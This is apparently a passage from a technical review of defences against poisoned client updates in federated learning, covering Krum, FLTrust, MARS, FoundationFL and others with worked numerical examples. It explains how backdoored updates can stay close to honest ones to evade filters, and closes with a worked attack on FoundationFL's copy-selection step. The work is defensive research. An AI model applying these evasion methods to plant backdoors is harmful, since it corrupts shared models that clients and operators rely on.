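Differences between honest updates lead filters to exclude honest clients and also help harmful updates pass. *GuardFed* (2025) notes that non-IID data hides small malicious changes especially well. Large models have a lot of room for such changes even when all clients hold similar data.

### Honest updates are far apart

Suppose a model has a million parameters, and each honest update is a common mean plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 in every parameter. Each parameter differs only slightly between updates, but the squared differences add up. The noise in one update has a length of about 0.001 × √1,000,000 = 1, so two honest updates, each with its own noise, are about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart.

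Now take the honest mean and shift every parameter by 0.0005, half the usual noise. The shift has a length of 0.5 and is nearly at right angles to any honest client's noise, so the distance to an honest update is √(1 + 0.25), or about 1.12. If the honest mean has a length of 0.5 and the shift is at right angles to it, the two measures give:

| Pair of updates | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity |
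|---|---|---|
| Two honest updates | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| An honest update and the shifted one | 1.12 | 0.32 |

The shifted update contains no random noise, so by both cosine similarity and Wasserstein distance it is closer to the honest updates than they are to each other. With 100 clients and f = 1, its Krum score is about 121, while honest clients score about 193. Krum selects the update with the lowest score, so it selects the shifted one. Krum's theorem doesn't cover this case because the honest updates are too scattered, with a spread around their mean of twice the mean's length.

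A server could flag updates that are too close to the others, as FoolsGold does. But if a malicious client trains normally on partly corrupted data, its update has its own random noise. With the same shift, that update is 1.50 from an honest one and has a cosine similarity of 0.18. In this idealised model, honest distances vary so little that a strict limit between 1.41 and 1.50 would still catch it. Real clients differ in their data and in the number of steps they take, so their distances presumably vary by far more than the 6% gap between those two values.

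### Whole-model measures dilute local changes

A harmful change can also be concentrated in a few parameters. If a client alters 100 of the million parameters by 0.01 each, ten times the usual noise, the squared distance from its update to an honest one rises from 2.00 to 2.01, and the cosine similarity falls from 0.200 to 0.199.

An honest client whose noise was 1% stronger than the other clients' would have squared distances of about 2.02. A limit strict enough to reject the local change would also reject this client.

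The dilution gets worse as models grow. In a network with 10,000 parameters and the same noise, the squared distance between honest updates is 0.02, and the same local change raises it by half, to 0.03. In a network with 100 million parameters, the change would raise it from 200 to 200.01. Tests on small networks may therefore overstate how sensitive a filter would be on a large one.

A rule that examines each parameter separately, as Bulyan does in its second stage, could detect the 100 altered values. But it would miss the shift of 0.0005, which is well within the normal range of every parameter.

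### Parameter distance and behaviour

Neither measure shows how a change affects the model's answers. Suppose a model scores one class by adding the weights of the features present in an input, and an ordinary input contains 10,000 of a million possible features. Random noise of 0.001 in every weight changes the score by about 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1, because the positive and negative errors mostly cancel. The local change, which adds 0.01 to each of 100 weights, raises the score by 1.0 if the input contains all 100 corresponding features.

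| Change to the weights | Length | Typical effect on an ordinary input | Effect on an input with all 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in all weights | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 added to 100 weights | 0.1 | Close to none | 1.0 |

The local change is a tenth as long as the noise but has ten times the effect on those inputs. If those inputs are rare, accuracy on ordinary test data barely changes.

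Neural networks have the same problem, although they aren't simple sums. *Beyond Passive Aggregation* (Pan and Tang, 2026) describes backdoored models as behaving differently from honest ones while having similar parameters. Conversely, if a client swaps two hidden neurons along with all their connections, the parameters may change a lot, but every prediction stays the same.

A backdoor can have little effect on ordinary accuracy. In the FLTrust test with doughnut labels, Perifanis and Pavlidis measured 96.5% accuracy on clean sketches when every client was malicious and the backdoor worked half the time, compared with about 97.6% without malicious clients.

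### Consequences for FLTrust, DeepSight and FedInv

FLTrust compares each client's update with the server's, which also contains random noise. Suppose the server's update, computed on the root dataset, has the same mean and as much noise as an honest client's. Honest clients then get trust scores of about 0.20, and a client that sends the shifted update gets 0.32. If 20 of 100 clients send it, together they receive 28% of the weight.

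FLTrust also rescales every update to the length of the server's. The shifted update has length 0.71 and the server's has length 1.12, so rescaling enlarges the shifted update by 58%. Ignoring the noise that remains after averaging, the aggregate points about 21 degrees away from the honest mean, compared with 11 degrees under plain averaging. These figures come from FLTrust's formula under idealised assumptions, not from measurements. In Perifanis and Pavlidis's tests, FLTrust gave malicious clients less weight than honest ones.

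DeepSight's output-layer measurements can't detect a change confined to earlier layers, though a backdoor of this kind may be hard to produce, since Rieger and colleagues failed to train one while keeping the output layer fixed. The division differences, or DDifs, might detect such a change because they compare predictions, but each DDif is an average over 20,000 random inputs. If a change tripled a class's probability on one input in a thousand and had no effect on the others, the DDif would rise only from 1 to 1.002. Small changes to the output layer would also rarely alter the number of Threshold Exceedings, because a class counts only if its energy reaches a cutoff, which is 10% to 32% of the largest energy. This too is an inference from the design.

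When FedInv matches dummy data to a client's update, it measures the mismatch by squared distance over all parameters. The local change to 100 parameters accounts for only 0.8% of the update's squared length. If the search stops while the mismatch is still larger than that, the dummy data may not reflect the change. Because the inversion is nonlinear, it could also magnify some small differences, so the effect on a large model is hard to predict. FedInv's successful tests used small networks, where such a change is diluted much less.

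### How much error a robust rule permits

Robustness theorems don't rule out such errors, because the error they permit grows with the spread of the honest updates. *Fixing by Mixing* gives a general definition that covers many aggregation rules. Let n be the number of clients and f the number that may be malicious. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any updates x₁, …, xₙ and any group S of n − f of them,

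‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²,

where i runs over the group S and x̄ is its mean. The left-hand side is the squared error, and the sum on the right, divided by the group's size, is the group's variance. The condition must hold for every possible group because the server doesn't know which one is honest.

For f below n/2, no rule can have a κ smaller than f/(n − 2f). Suppose, for example, that f = 1 and that five of six clients send the number 0 while the sixth sends 1. If the client that sent 1 is malicious, the honest values are all 0 and their variance is zero, so the rule must return exactly 0. If one of the clients that sent 0 is malicious instead, the honest values are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.16. The rule receives the same six numbers, so it must still return 0. Its squared error is then 0.04, which is a quarter of the variance and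 matches f/(n − 2f).

*Fixing by Mixing* gives bounds that show how κ grows for common rules. The table applies these bounds to 100 clients, without numerical constants. The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest, while the coordinate-wise median takes each parameter's middle value.

| Rule | f = 1 | f = 20 | f = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.01 | 0.33 | 2 |
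| Trimmed mean | 0.01 | 0.44 | 6 |
| Krum | 1.01 | 1.33 | 3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.02 | 1.78 | 9 |

Even with a single malicious client, Krum and the median can have an error about as large as the spread of the honest clients' updates. The trimmed mean's error bound is almost zero when the number of malicious clients, f, is small.

In the million-parameter example, the honest variance is 1. With 20 of 100 clients malicious, even a rule that reached the lower limit would guarantee only an error of at most √(1/3), or about 0.58. The shift has a length of 0.5, so the rule could return the shifted update itself and still meet its guarantee. It could also return zero, which is 0.5 away from the honest mean.

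These errors affect the trained model too. *Fixing by Mixing* analyses clients that compute gradients on all their data, with G² as a limit on how much these gradients vary between honest clients. After T rounds with a suitable learning rate, the squared length of the honest clients' average gradient at the chosen model is at most

4κG² + 4L(ℓ₀ − ℓ*) / T.

Here L bounds how fast the gradients can change, ℓ₀ is the honest clients' average loss at the start, and ℓ* is the lowest value that loss can approach. More rounds shrink the second term but don't change the first, which comes from differences between the clients' data. No algorithm can guarantee a remaining error of a smaller order than (f/n)G². If the clients' full gradients were identical, G would be zero, and there would be no differences between them to mask a small shift.

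Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, extend this analysis to clients that train for several steps. With suitable step sizes, the error that remains after long training is of the order of

(share of malicious clients) × (σ²/K + ζ²),

where σ² is the variance from random sampling, K is the number of local steps and ζ² measures the differences between clients' data. For example, let the share be 20%, σ² be 1 and ζ² be 0.1. Ignoring constants, the error is 0.22 with one local step, 0.04 with ten and 0.022 with a hundred. Longer local training averages out the random noise, but it can't bring the error below the 0.02 that comes from non-IID data.

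All these results are upper limits or worst cases. They allow for a harmful shift of a certain size, but they don't show that every shift of that size does harm.

### What limits the damage

Averaging dilutes a malicious update. If one of 100 clients sends an update shifted by 0.5, the average moves by 0.005, while the honest clients' noise moves it by about 0.1. It takes 20 clients sending the shifted update to move the average by 0.1. Krum keeps only one update, so nothing dilutes the shift, and if it selects the shifted update, the model moves by the full 0.5.

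Clipping doesn't remove a small shift. The shifted update's length is 0.71, below the honest clients' typical 1.12, so a server that clips to the median leaves it unchanged. But if all updates get equal weight, clipping prevents 20 of 100 clients from contributing more than 0.2 × 1.12 = 0.22 to the average in one round.

Attackers may have more influence in some rounds than their overall share suggests. Servers often select a few clients at random, and Allouah and colleagues show that when these samples are small, at least one round is likely to have a malicious majority. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server selects ten each round. The chance of a malicious majority, meaning at least six of the ten, is about 0.4% in one round but about 55% over 200 rounds. Selecting more clients each round reduces this risk.

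A small shift also matters more if the attacker repeats it. With 20 malicious clients, random noise in the average has a length of about 0.09. Over 100 rounds, independent noise of this size partly cancels and adds up to about 0.9. A shift of 0.1 in the same direction every round adds up to 10, unless the honest clients' training counteracts it.

Pan and Tang model this contest for networks in which clients exchange models directly, without a central server. A backdoor weakens when clients average their models and when honest clients train, and malicious clients keep adding to it. For a single shared model, a simplified version of their equation is

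s ← (1 − λ)s + u,

where s is the backdoor's strength, λ is the share that honest training removes each round, and u is what the attackers add. The strength levels off at u/λ. If u is 0.1 and honest training removes 10% per round, it approaches 1.0, ten times what the attackers add in one round. If honest training removes half, it approaches only 0.2. Pan and Tang acknowledge that the steady decay is an approximation, since real networks forget backdoors in more complicated ways.

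Training by honest clients can make a model forget a backdoor, and their training settings can greatly affect how quickly this happens. Lachnit and Karame measured a backdoor's 50% lifespan, the number of rounds after the attack ends until it no longer works on more than half of triggered inputs. Better training settings for the honest clients shortened the lifespan of A3FL by up to 98.6% without any filter, while clean accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points. This forgetting helps only after the attackers stop or lose influence, because attackers who take part throughout training can keep renewing the backdoor.

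### How much harm tests have found

Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022) tested six aggregation rules against six untargeted attacks in about 1,500 trials in *Blades*. They noted that small deviations can get past many rules when honest updates vary enough, and concluded that earlier studies may have overrated their defences by testing them in too few settings.

Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, later tested two attacks called Min-Max and Min-Sum. Both keep malicious updates within the distances that honest updates have from one another. Min-Max limits the largest distance and Min-Sum the total. A fifth of the clients were malicious. Each cell gives the error rate without an attack, followed by the error rate under Min-Max:

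| Dataset | FedAvg | Trimmed mean | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.05 / 0.90 | 0.06 / 0.19 | 0.05 / 0.19 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.18 / 0.30 | 0.21 / 0.24 | 0.23 / 0.31 |
| HAR | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.07 / 0.16 | 0.07 / 0.17 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 0.17 / 0.34 | 0.21 / 0.40 | 0.23 / 0.49 |

The trimmed mean and the median helped greatly on MNIST, but on HAR and Purchase they did worse than plain averaging (FedAvg). Both rules cut the success rate of the scaling backdoor, which relies on very long updates, from 41–91% under FedAvg to at most 3%. They work on individual parameters and aren't similarity filters, but the results show that a defence can stop a crude attack and still give little protection against updates that stay close to honest ones.

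A larger comparison shows how much the damage depends on the setting. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 15 attacks against 17 defences, including Krum, FLTrust, DeepSight and FLAME. The table gives the model's accuracy, averaged over the defences, when clients sent one gradient per round:

| Dataset | Data | No attack | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | IID | 96.9% | 87.2% | 87.9% |
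| MNIST | Non-IID | 93.7% | 27.6% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | IID | 74.7% | 67.1% | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Non-IID | 63.0% | 49.9% | 50.6% |

As expected, the attacks did more damage with non-IID data, because honest updates are more widely scattered and leave more room for poisoned ones. When clients took several steps before sending an update, accuracy on non-IID MNIST was about as low, at 35.2% and 24.5% under the two attacks, but average accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only about one percentage point.

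Staying close to honest updates also limits what an attacker can achieve. Across all CIFAR-10 settings, accuracy averaged 65.7% under both Min-Max and Min-Sum. It was lower under two much cruder attacks, at 50.3% when malicious clients sent random noise and 54.2% when they reversed their updates. Zhang and colleagues conclude that trying too hard to avoid detection can weaken an attack.

Averages over many defences also hide large differences between them. On non-IID MNIST with one gradient per round, FLTrust's accuracy averaged 88.3% over the eight model-poisoning attacks, compared with 55.0% for FLAME, 45.5% for Krum and 35.8% for DeepSight. Most of the attacks therefore did FLTrust little harm, although in theory its formula could favour a small shift. Zhang and colleagues attribute its success to a root dataset with the same distribution as the clients' data, which a real server may not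 have.

Dou and colleagues report how often filters mistake malicious clients for honest ones. They tested an adaptive attack by an attacker who knew every client's model and the aggregation rule, with 30 of 100 clients malicious. The paper appears to have swapped its columns for false positives and false negatives, because its overall detection rates on CIFAR-10 fit only if they are exchanged. With that correction, the results on CIFAR-10 are:

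| Filter | Malicious clients missed, scaling backdoor | Malicious clients missed, adaptive attack | Honest clients flagged, adaptive attack | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 7% | 34% | 18% | 72% | 59% |
| DeepSight | 12% | 29% | 20% | 75% | 62% |
| FLTrust | 41% | 37% | 27% | 81% | 62% |

FLAME and DeepSight missed far more malicious clients under the adaptive attack than under the scaling backdoor, while FLTrust missed many under both. All three also flagged a substantial share of honest clients, so stricter limits would presumably have excluded more of them. The adaptive attack doesn't test small changes alone, and Dou and colleagues were comparing these filters with their own defence. Still, each filter lost 13 to 19 percentage points of accuracy while accepting about a third of the malicious clients.

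## Can finer comparisons catch what whole-model filters miss?

A distance computed over the whole model dilutes changes to a few parameters and shows little about how the model behaves. Several newer defences address this by comparing single layers, scoring neurons or testing the models' outputs. Others combine several checks, or keep an old aggregation rule and change its inputs.

### Comparing one layer at a time

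García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025), in *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance*, apply existing rules to each layer of a network separately. In one of their image networks, the first convolutional layer has about 600 parameters and the first fully connected layer has 1.6 million, so the large layer almost entirely determines the distance between two updates. With Krum as the rule, their server does the following:

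1. It shortens long updates to the median length.
2. For each layer, it computes the cosine distances between the clients' updates to that layer and uses Krum to select one client's version.
3. It joins the selected layers into one update, so different layers may come from different clients.

In the earlier example, a client altered 100 of a million parameters by ten times the usual noise, and the cosine similarity between its update and an honest one hardly changed. If all 100 were in a layer of 600 parameters, the similarity within that layer would fall from 0.20 to about 0.05. In a layer with 1.6 million parameters, the similarity would again hardly change.

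The tests used label flipping, in which malicious clients train on random labels. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, and the model has to recognise whether the person is smiling. In its non-IID version, each client holds one person's photographs. Each cell gives average accuracy without an attack, followed by accuracy under attack:

| Rule and dataset | Original | By layer | Cosine | Both |
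|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, CIFAR-10 | 84.4% / 83.6% | 86.5% / 86.0% | 83.6% / 83.8% | 87.1% / 84.6% |
| Krum, non-IID CelebA | 72.4% / 72.3% | 71.2% / 84.1% | 87.0% / 85.7% | 88.5% / 88.7% |
| Multi-Krum, CIFAR-10 | 82.8% / 82.6% | 82.8% / 82.7% | 94.6% / 94.6% | 94.6% / 94.3% |
| Multi-Krum, non-IID CelebA | 81.0% / 82.9% | 78.9% / 75.7% | 90.1% / 90.4% | 90.2% / 89.9% |

The paper calls the second rule Bulyan, but the rule it describes averages the five updates with the lowest Krum scores, which is Multi-Krum. The combined method raised Krum's accuracy on CelebA by about 16 percentage points both with and without an attack, and the attack barely affected the original rules. The results therefore show that the method makes better use of honest updates, but they don't show that it catches more malicious ones.

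García-Márquez and colleagues also claim that working layer by layer gives a better theoretical guarantee, but their argument doesn't establish this. Krum's theorem depends on the ratio of the honest updates' scatter to the gradient's length. A single layer has less scatter than the whole model, as they point out, but its gradient is also shorter. Their bound uses the layer with the highest ratio, which can never be lower than the whole model's ratio. For example, if two layers each have a scatter of 0.1 and their gradients have lengths of 1 and 0.5, their ratios are 0.10 and 0.20, while the whole model's ratio is 0.13.

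*AlignIns* (2025) compares individual parameters as well as whole updates. The server first checks how well each update agrees with the overall direction of training. Then, for each parameter, it finds the sign that most clients' updates share, and it measures how often the signs of a client's largest values match. It rejects clients whose agreement is unusually high or low.

Whether this detects a local change depends on how many values the server examines. In the million-parameter example, suppose the honest mean of each parameter is 0.0005 or −0.0005 and the noise is 0.001. About 98% of an honest update's 1,000 largest values then have the majority sign. The malicious client's 100 altered values are all among its 1,000 largest, and if half of them have the wrong sign, only about 93% of those 1,000 match the majority. If the server examined the 300,000 largest values instead, the difference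 would be too small to distinguish from the noise.

### Scoring neurons for signs of a backdoor

In *MARS*, Wan, Ning and colleagues (2025) argue that distances and angles fail because they aren't necessarily related to backdoors. They examined 20 clients, four of which used 3DFed, an attack that disguises malicious updates with noise, sends decoys and adapts to whether the server accepted its earlier updates. The malicious updates had a cosine similarity of about −0.08 with honest ones. Some pairs of honest updates were much less similar (−0.54) and others much more (0.77), so the malicious ones didn't stand out.

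MARS instead estimates how strongly each neuron could respond to a trigger. Ideally, the server would add the trigger to clean inputs and measure how much the neuron's output changes, but it has neither the trigger nor the inputs. Wan and colleagues therefore derive an upper limit. If the trigger changes an input by a distance t, the output of neuron k in layer l changes by at most

aₖ × A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₗ₋₁ × t,

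where A₁ to Aₗ₋₁ are the largest factors by which the earlier layers can amplify a difference between two inputs, and aₖ is the same factor for the neuron itself. Mathematicians call such a factor a Lipschitz constant. For a simple neuron it is the length of the weight vector, so weights of (3, 4) give 5.

Only aₖ differs between neurons in the same layer of one model, so MARS uses it as the neuron's score. But MARS then compares scores between clients, whose earlier layers may also differ. The derivation doesn't justify that comparison, so the support for the score is mainly experimental.

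In each round the server does the following:

1. It scores the neurons of every local model.
2. It keeps the highest 5% of scores in each layer and joins them into one list per client.
3. It splits the clients into two clusters using the Wasserstein distance between their lists.
4. If the two clusters' average lists are less than 0.03 apart, it accepts everybody. Otherwise, it rejects the cluster with the higher scores.

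Wan and colleagues illustrate the choice of distance with three short lists. Two backdoored models have scores of (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and (5, 5, 3, 2, 2), and an honest model has (1, 1, 1, 1, 1):

| Measure | Between the backdoored models | First backdoored and honest | Second backdoored and honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 6.16 | 5.48 | 6.16 |
| Cosine distance | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
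| Wasserstein distance | 0.40 | 2.00 | 2.40 |

Only the Wasserstein distance groups the two backdoored models, because it ignores the order of the scores. Two clients can learn the same backdoor with different neurons, and their lists of scores will still be similar.

FedInv's use of the Wasserstein distance ignores only the order of the reconstructed examples, while MARS needs no reconstruction and ignores which neuron and even which layer a score comes from. FedInv treats a client far from most others as suspicious, whatever makes it different. Because MARS treats only high scores as suspicious, the server can reject the larger cluster and doesn't need an honest majority.

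The main tests had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, with four malicious clients among the 20 in each round. The table shows the results under 3DFed on CIFAR-10 for three values of the Dirichlet parameter α. Each cell gives the true positive rate, the false positive rate and the attack success rate:

| Filter | α = 10 (nearly IID) | α = 0.9 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 5% / 24% / 99% | 0% / 25% / 97% | 18% / 21% / 99% |
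| FLAME | 100% / 31% / 10% | 3% / 56% / 98% | 0% / 56% / 97% |
| DeepSight | 0% / 6% / 70% | 0% / 6% / 99% | 0% / 44% / 98% |
| MARS | 100% / 0% / 9% | 100% / 0% / 10% | 100% / 0% / 9% |

An attack success rate of about 10% means the attack failed, because a tenth of the test images belong to the attacker's chosen class anyway. MARS also made no mistakes on CIFAR-10 when the share of malicious clients varied from zero to 95%.

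Wan and colleagues tested the distance measure by replacing it while leaving the rest of MARS unchanged. They used CerP, an attack that adjusts its trigger so the malicious model can stay close to honest ones. MARS caught all the malicious clients with the Wasserstein distance, 35% with Euclidean distance and 33% with cosine distance. This supports ignoring the order of the scores, but it doesn't show that the Wasserstein distance is necessary, since sorting each list of scores and then using Euclidean distance might work about as well.

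MARS can also detect some untargeted attacks. Against Little Is Enough, an attack known for its stealth, MARS caught every malicious client, while Multi-Krum caught none. The model's accuracy was 60.9% with MARS and 34.2% with Multi-Krum, compared with 63.5% without an attack.

MARS takes 6.6 seconds per round in total, compared with 3.9 for FLAME and 101.7 for DeepSight. It is fast partly because it skips the fully connected layers. When attackers changed only those layers, MARS rejected every honest client and accepted every malicious one, although the backdoor didn't work. With all layers included, MARS caught every malicious client but still rejected a quarter of the honest ones.

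### Comparing the models' answers

Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*, compare how local models respond to the same inputs. Their server needs clean test data, and most clients must be honest. It works as follows:

1. The server feeds 100 test inputs from each class to every local model.
2. For each pair of inputs, it computes the cosine distance between the model's two output vectors. With ten classes, this gives 499,500 distances per client, which form the client's representational dissimilarity matrix.
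3. It compares two clients by calculating one minus the correlation between their matrices.
4. It calculates each client's local outlier factor, which compares how densely other clients surround it with how densely they surround its neighbours. An honest client in a tight group gets about 1. The server rejects clients above a threshold, typically 1.5, and repeats the step with those that remain, since removing obvious attackers can make others stand out.

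Suppose the inputs are two photographs of cats and one of a dog. If a model's outputs for the two cats are 0.1 apart, and they are 0.9 and 0.8 from its output for the dog, the model separates the classes well. If a second client's model gives distances of 0.2, 1.0 and 0.9, each is 0.1 larger but the pattern is the same, so the distance between the two clients is zero. Swapping hidden neurons doesn't change the matrix of these output distances, which solves one problem with comparing parameters.

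Swapping the output classes doesn't change the matrix either. If a malicious model labeled every cat a dog and every dog a cat with the same confidence as an honest model, their matrices would be identical. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for backdoors, but it could miss this drastic form of label flipping.

In tests with ten clients, up to four of them malicious, the method flagged 1.4% of honest clients with IID data and 1.6% with non-IID data. It missed none of the malicious clients with IID data and 0.6% of them with non-IID data. When four clients poisoned the model in every round, the attack success rate was at most 4.9% on each of the five datasets. The comparison covered four other defences, but not Krum, FLAME or DeepSight.

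These results may partly reflect how the malicious clients trained. In the image tests, they made ten passes over their data while honest clients made five, which alone could make their outputs different. The test inputs also contain no trigger, so the method relies on the backdoor changing outputs on ordinary inputs.

### Planting a watermark

The idea for Coward's server-planted backdoor came from an experiment in which Li and colleagues planted two backdoors with different targets in the same CIFAR-10 model, one after the other. The second backdoor weakened the first much more than ordinary training did.

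For a CIFAR-10 task, the server takes 1,000 images of handwritten characters and assigns each kind of character a fixed CIFAR-10 label. To create a watermark, it adds a trigger to 200 of the images and trains the global model to assign them all to one class, such as class 8. After the clients have trained, the server runs each local model on the triggered images and rejects the client if the model assigns fewer than 5% of them to that class.

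With ten classes, this threshold is below what guessing would produce. An honest model that forgot the watermark and spread its predictions evenly would still choose class 8 about 10% of the time and pass. The test therefore flags models that choose the watermark's class less often than chance, as they might after learning to assign triggered images to another class. With 100 classes, such an honest model would choose class 8 only about 1% of the time and fail.

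An earlier defence, BackdoorIndicator, used the opposite principle. Backdoors with the same target tend to reinforce each other, so it rejected clients whose models retained the planted labels too well. But neural networks often assign unfamiliar images to some class with high confidence, so an honest client's model could score high by accident. In Coward, a high score counts in the client's favour, so such accidents do less harm.

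Coward's main tests don't include 3DFed or CerP. Wan and colleagues found that BackdoorIndicator caught at least 90% of malicious clients under a simple backdoor attack, at most 48% under CerP and none under 3DFed. Coward might do better because it looks for the opposite sign, but this needs testing.

### Filtering first, then aggregating robustly

A server can combine filters to avoid relying on a single signal. If two independent filters each catch 70% of malicious clients, together they catch 91%. But if each also rejects 10% of honest clients, together they reject 19%. The gain is smaller when the same disguise gets past both filters.

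A server can also filter the clients and then limit the influence of those that remain, as DeepSight does with clipping. The choice of second stage matters. GAS, a defence that Fang and colleagues tested, splits each update into parts and combines each part across clients with a robust rule such as the trimmed mean. It uses the results to score the clients, removes the f most suspicious clients and takes a plain average of the rest.

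Fang and colleagues also propose FoundationFL, which has no filter. They argue that new aggregation rules may be unnecessary if the server adds synthetic updates to the clients' own before applying an old rule. The table compares both defences with the trimmed mean alone, with 20% of clients malicious. Each cell gives the error rate under the Min-Max attack, followed by the success rate of the scaling backdoor:

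| Dataset | Trimmed mean | GAS with trimmed mean | FoundationFL with trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.19 / 2% | 0.10 / 47% | 0.05 / 2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.24 / 1% | 0.26 / 62% | 0.19 / 3% |
| HAR | 0.16 / 2% | 0.12 / 92% | 0.09 / 1% |
| Purchase | 0.40 / 2% | 0.37 / 1% | 0.21 / 2% |

GAS reduced the error under the Min-Max attack on three datasets, but the scaling backdoor also succeeded on three. Plain averaging doesn't limit the length of updates the filter wrongly accepts, so clipping would probably have helped.

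### Adding synthetic updates

FoundationFL's synthetic updates are copies of one client's update. The server chooses it in three steps:

1. For each parameter, it finds the largest and smallest values that any client sent. These form two extreme vectors.
2. It measures each update's distance to the nearer of the two.
3. It selects the update for which this distance is greatest and adds copies of it, by default half as many as there are clients.

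The server then applies the trimmed mean or the coordinate-wise median to the enlarged set. For the six example clients, the extreme vectors are (1.1, 1.0) and (−3, −0.5). Client C has the greatest distance from them, so the server adds three copies of its vector, (1.1, −0.1). The copies move the trimmed mean from (0.73, 0.08), about 12 degrees from the honest mean, to (0.89, 0.00), which is 18 degrees away. They strengthen the majority but also reduce the influence of client E, whose data are unusual.

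FoundationFL did very well in the tests, and its error without an attack matched FedAvg's on all four datasets. Its robustness depends on how the synthetic updates are chosen. When Fang and colleagues drew them at random, using the mean and spread of the clients' values, the scaling backdoor succeeded every time on MNIST with trimmed-mean aggregation. Malicious clients affect that mean and spread, and therefore the random updates.

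The convergence proof doesn't cover the method that Fang and colleagues tested. The proof assumes that the server generates synthetic updates from clean data with the same distribution as the clients' data, but in the tested method the synthetic updates are copies of an update that could be malicious. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, 50 copies of a malicious update would give the attackers 70 of the 150 updates, and with 25 malicious clients they would have half.

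### Text and larger models

The tests on text used small models. Zhang and colleagues classified news with a two-layer network and questions with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence. Wan and colleagues used an LSTM for film reviews, and MARS caught every malicious client in that test. Neither team fine-tuned a language model, and García-Márquez and colleagues leave language tasks for future work.

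In the test closest to a language model, Wan and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer, an image model with a similar architecture. After 20 rounds, the attack success rate was 99.9% with FedAvg and 10.0% with MARS, and accuracy with MARS was 97.9%. They also tested MARS on ImageNet, but only against simple model replacement, because they couldn't get 3DFed or CerP to work there. Comparing layers separately may help less in large language models, since a single layer can contain many millions of parameters.

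### Attackers who know the defence

A fair test has to include an attacker who knows the filter's formula and settings and trains the malicious model both to carry the backdoor and to pass the filter. The test should also vary how much effort the attacker puts into passing, as the results for MARS show.

Wan and colleagues had the attackers add a penalty for high neuron scores to their training objective. They also tested a variant, MARS*, which accepts the larger cluster instead of the one with lower scores. Each cell gives the true positive rate, the false positive rate and the attack success rate:

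| Weight of the penalty | MARS | MARS* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% / 0% / 10% | 100% / 0% / 10% |
| 0.05 | 0% / 98% / 100% | 100% / 0% / 9% |
| 0.1 | 0% / 99% / 100% | 100% / 0% / 9% |

MARS seemed secure at 0.01, but at 0.05 the malicious models had lower scores than the honest ones, so the server rejected the wrong cluster. MARS* avoids this but needs an honest majority, which removes one of the main advantages of the original. The attackers also pushed their scores as low as they could instead of matching them to honest scores. A penalty for differing from the honest distribution would be a harder test for both versions.

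Zhang and colleagues only discuss such an attacker. They argue that to look honest, attackers would have to poison less data or use fewer clients, which would make the backdoor too weak to matter. But an attacker could train a model to reproduce an honest dissimilarity matrix on clean inputs, much as Rieger and colleagues' attackers imitated honest DDifs. The server also sets one of its limits from early rounds, assuming that attackers wait until later. Attackers who start immediately could raise that limit.

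The Coward paper tested attackers who imitated the watermark. They often evaded detection, but their backdoor worked poorly. The layerwise cosine method has been tested only against label flipping, and an attacker who knew about it could put the malicious changes in the largest layer.

Fang and colleagues assume that attackers know the aggregation rule and every client's update, but not the synthetic updates, because the server is secure. However, the server creates the synthetic updates by copying an update it selects with a fixed formula, so these attackers could work out which one it will copy. The main tests include attacks optimised against the trimmed mean and Krum, but none aimed at this selection step.

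In the million-parameter example, such an attack might start with one of 100 clients sending an update that has the usual noise plus a harmful shift of length 0.5, which raises half the parameters and lowers the other half. The shift puts the update about 2.77 from both extreme vectors, slightly further than the 2.73 for honest updates, so the server copies it 50 times. With the copies and the trimmed mean, the shift moves the model by about 0.17, over 30 times as far as the 0.005 it would under plain averaging. Real honest updates vary more than this idealised noise, so an attacker might need a larger shift to be sure the server selects the update.
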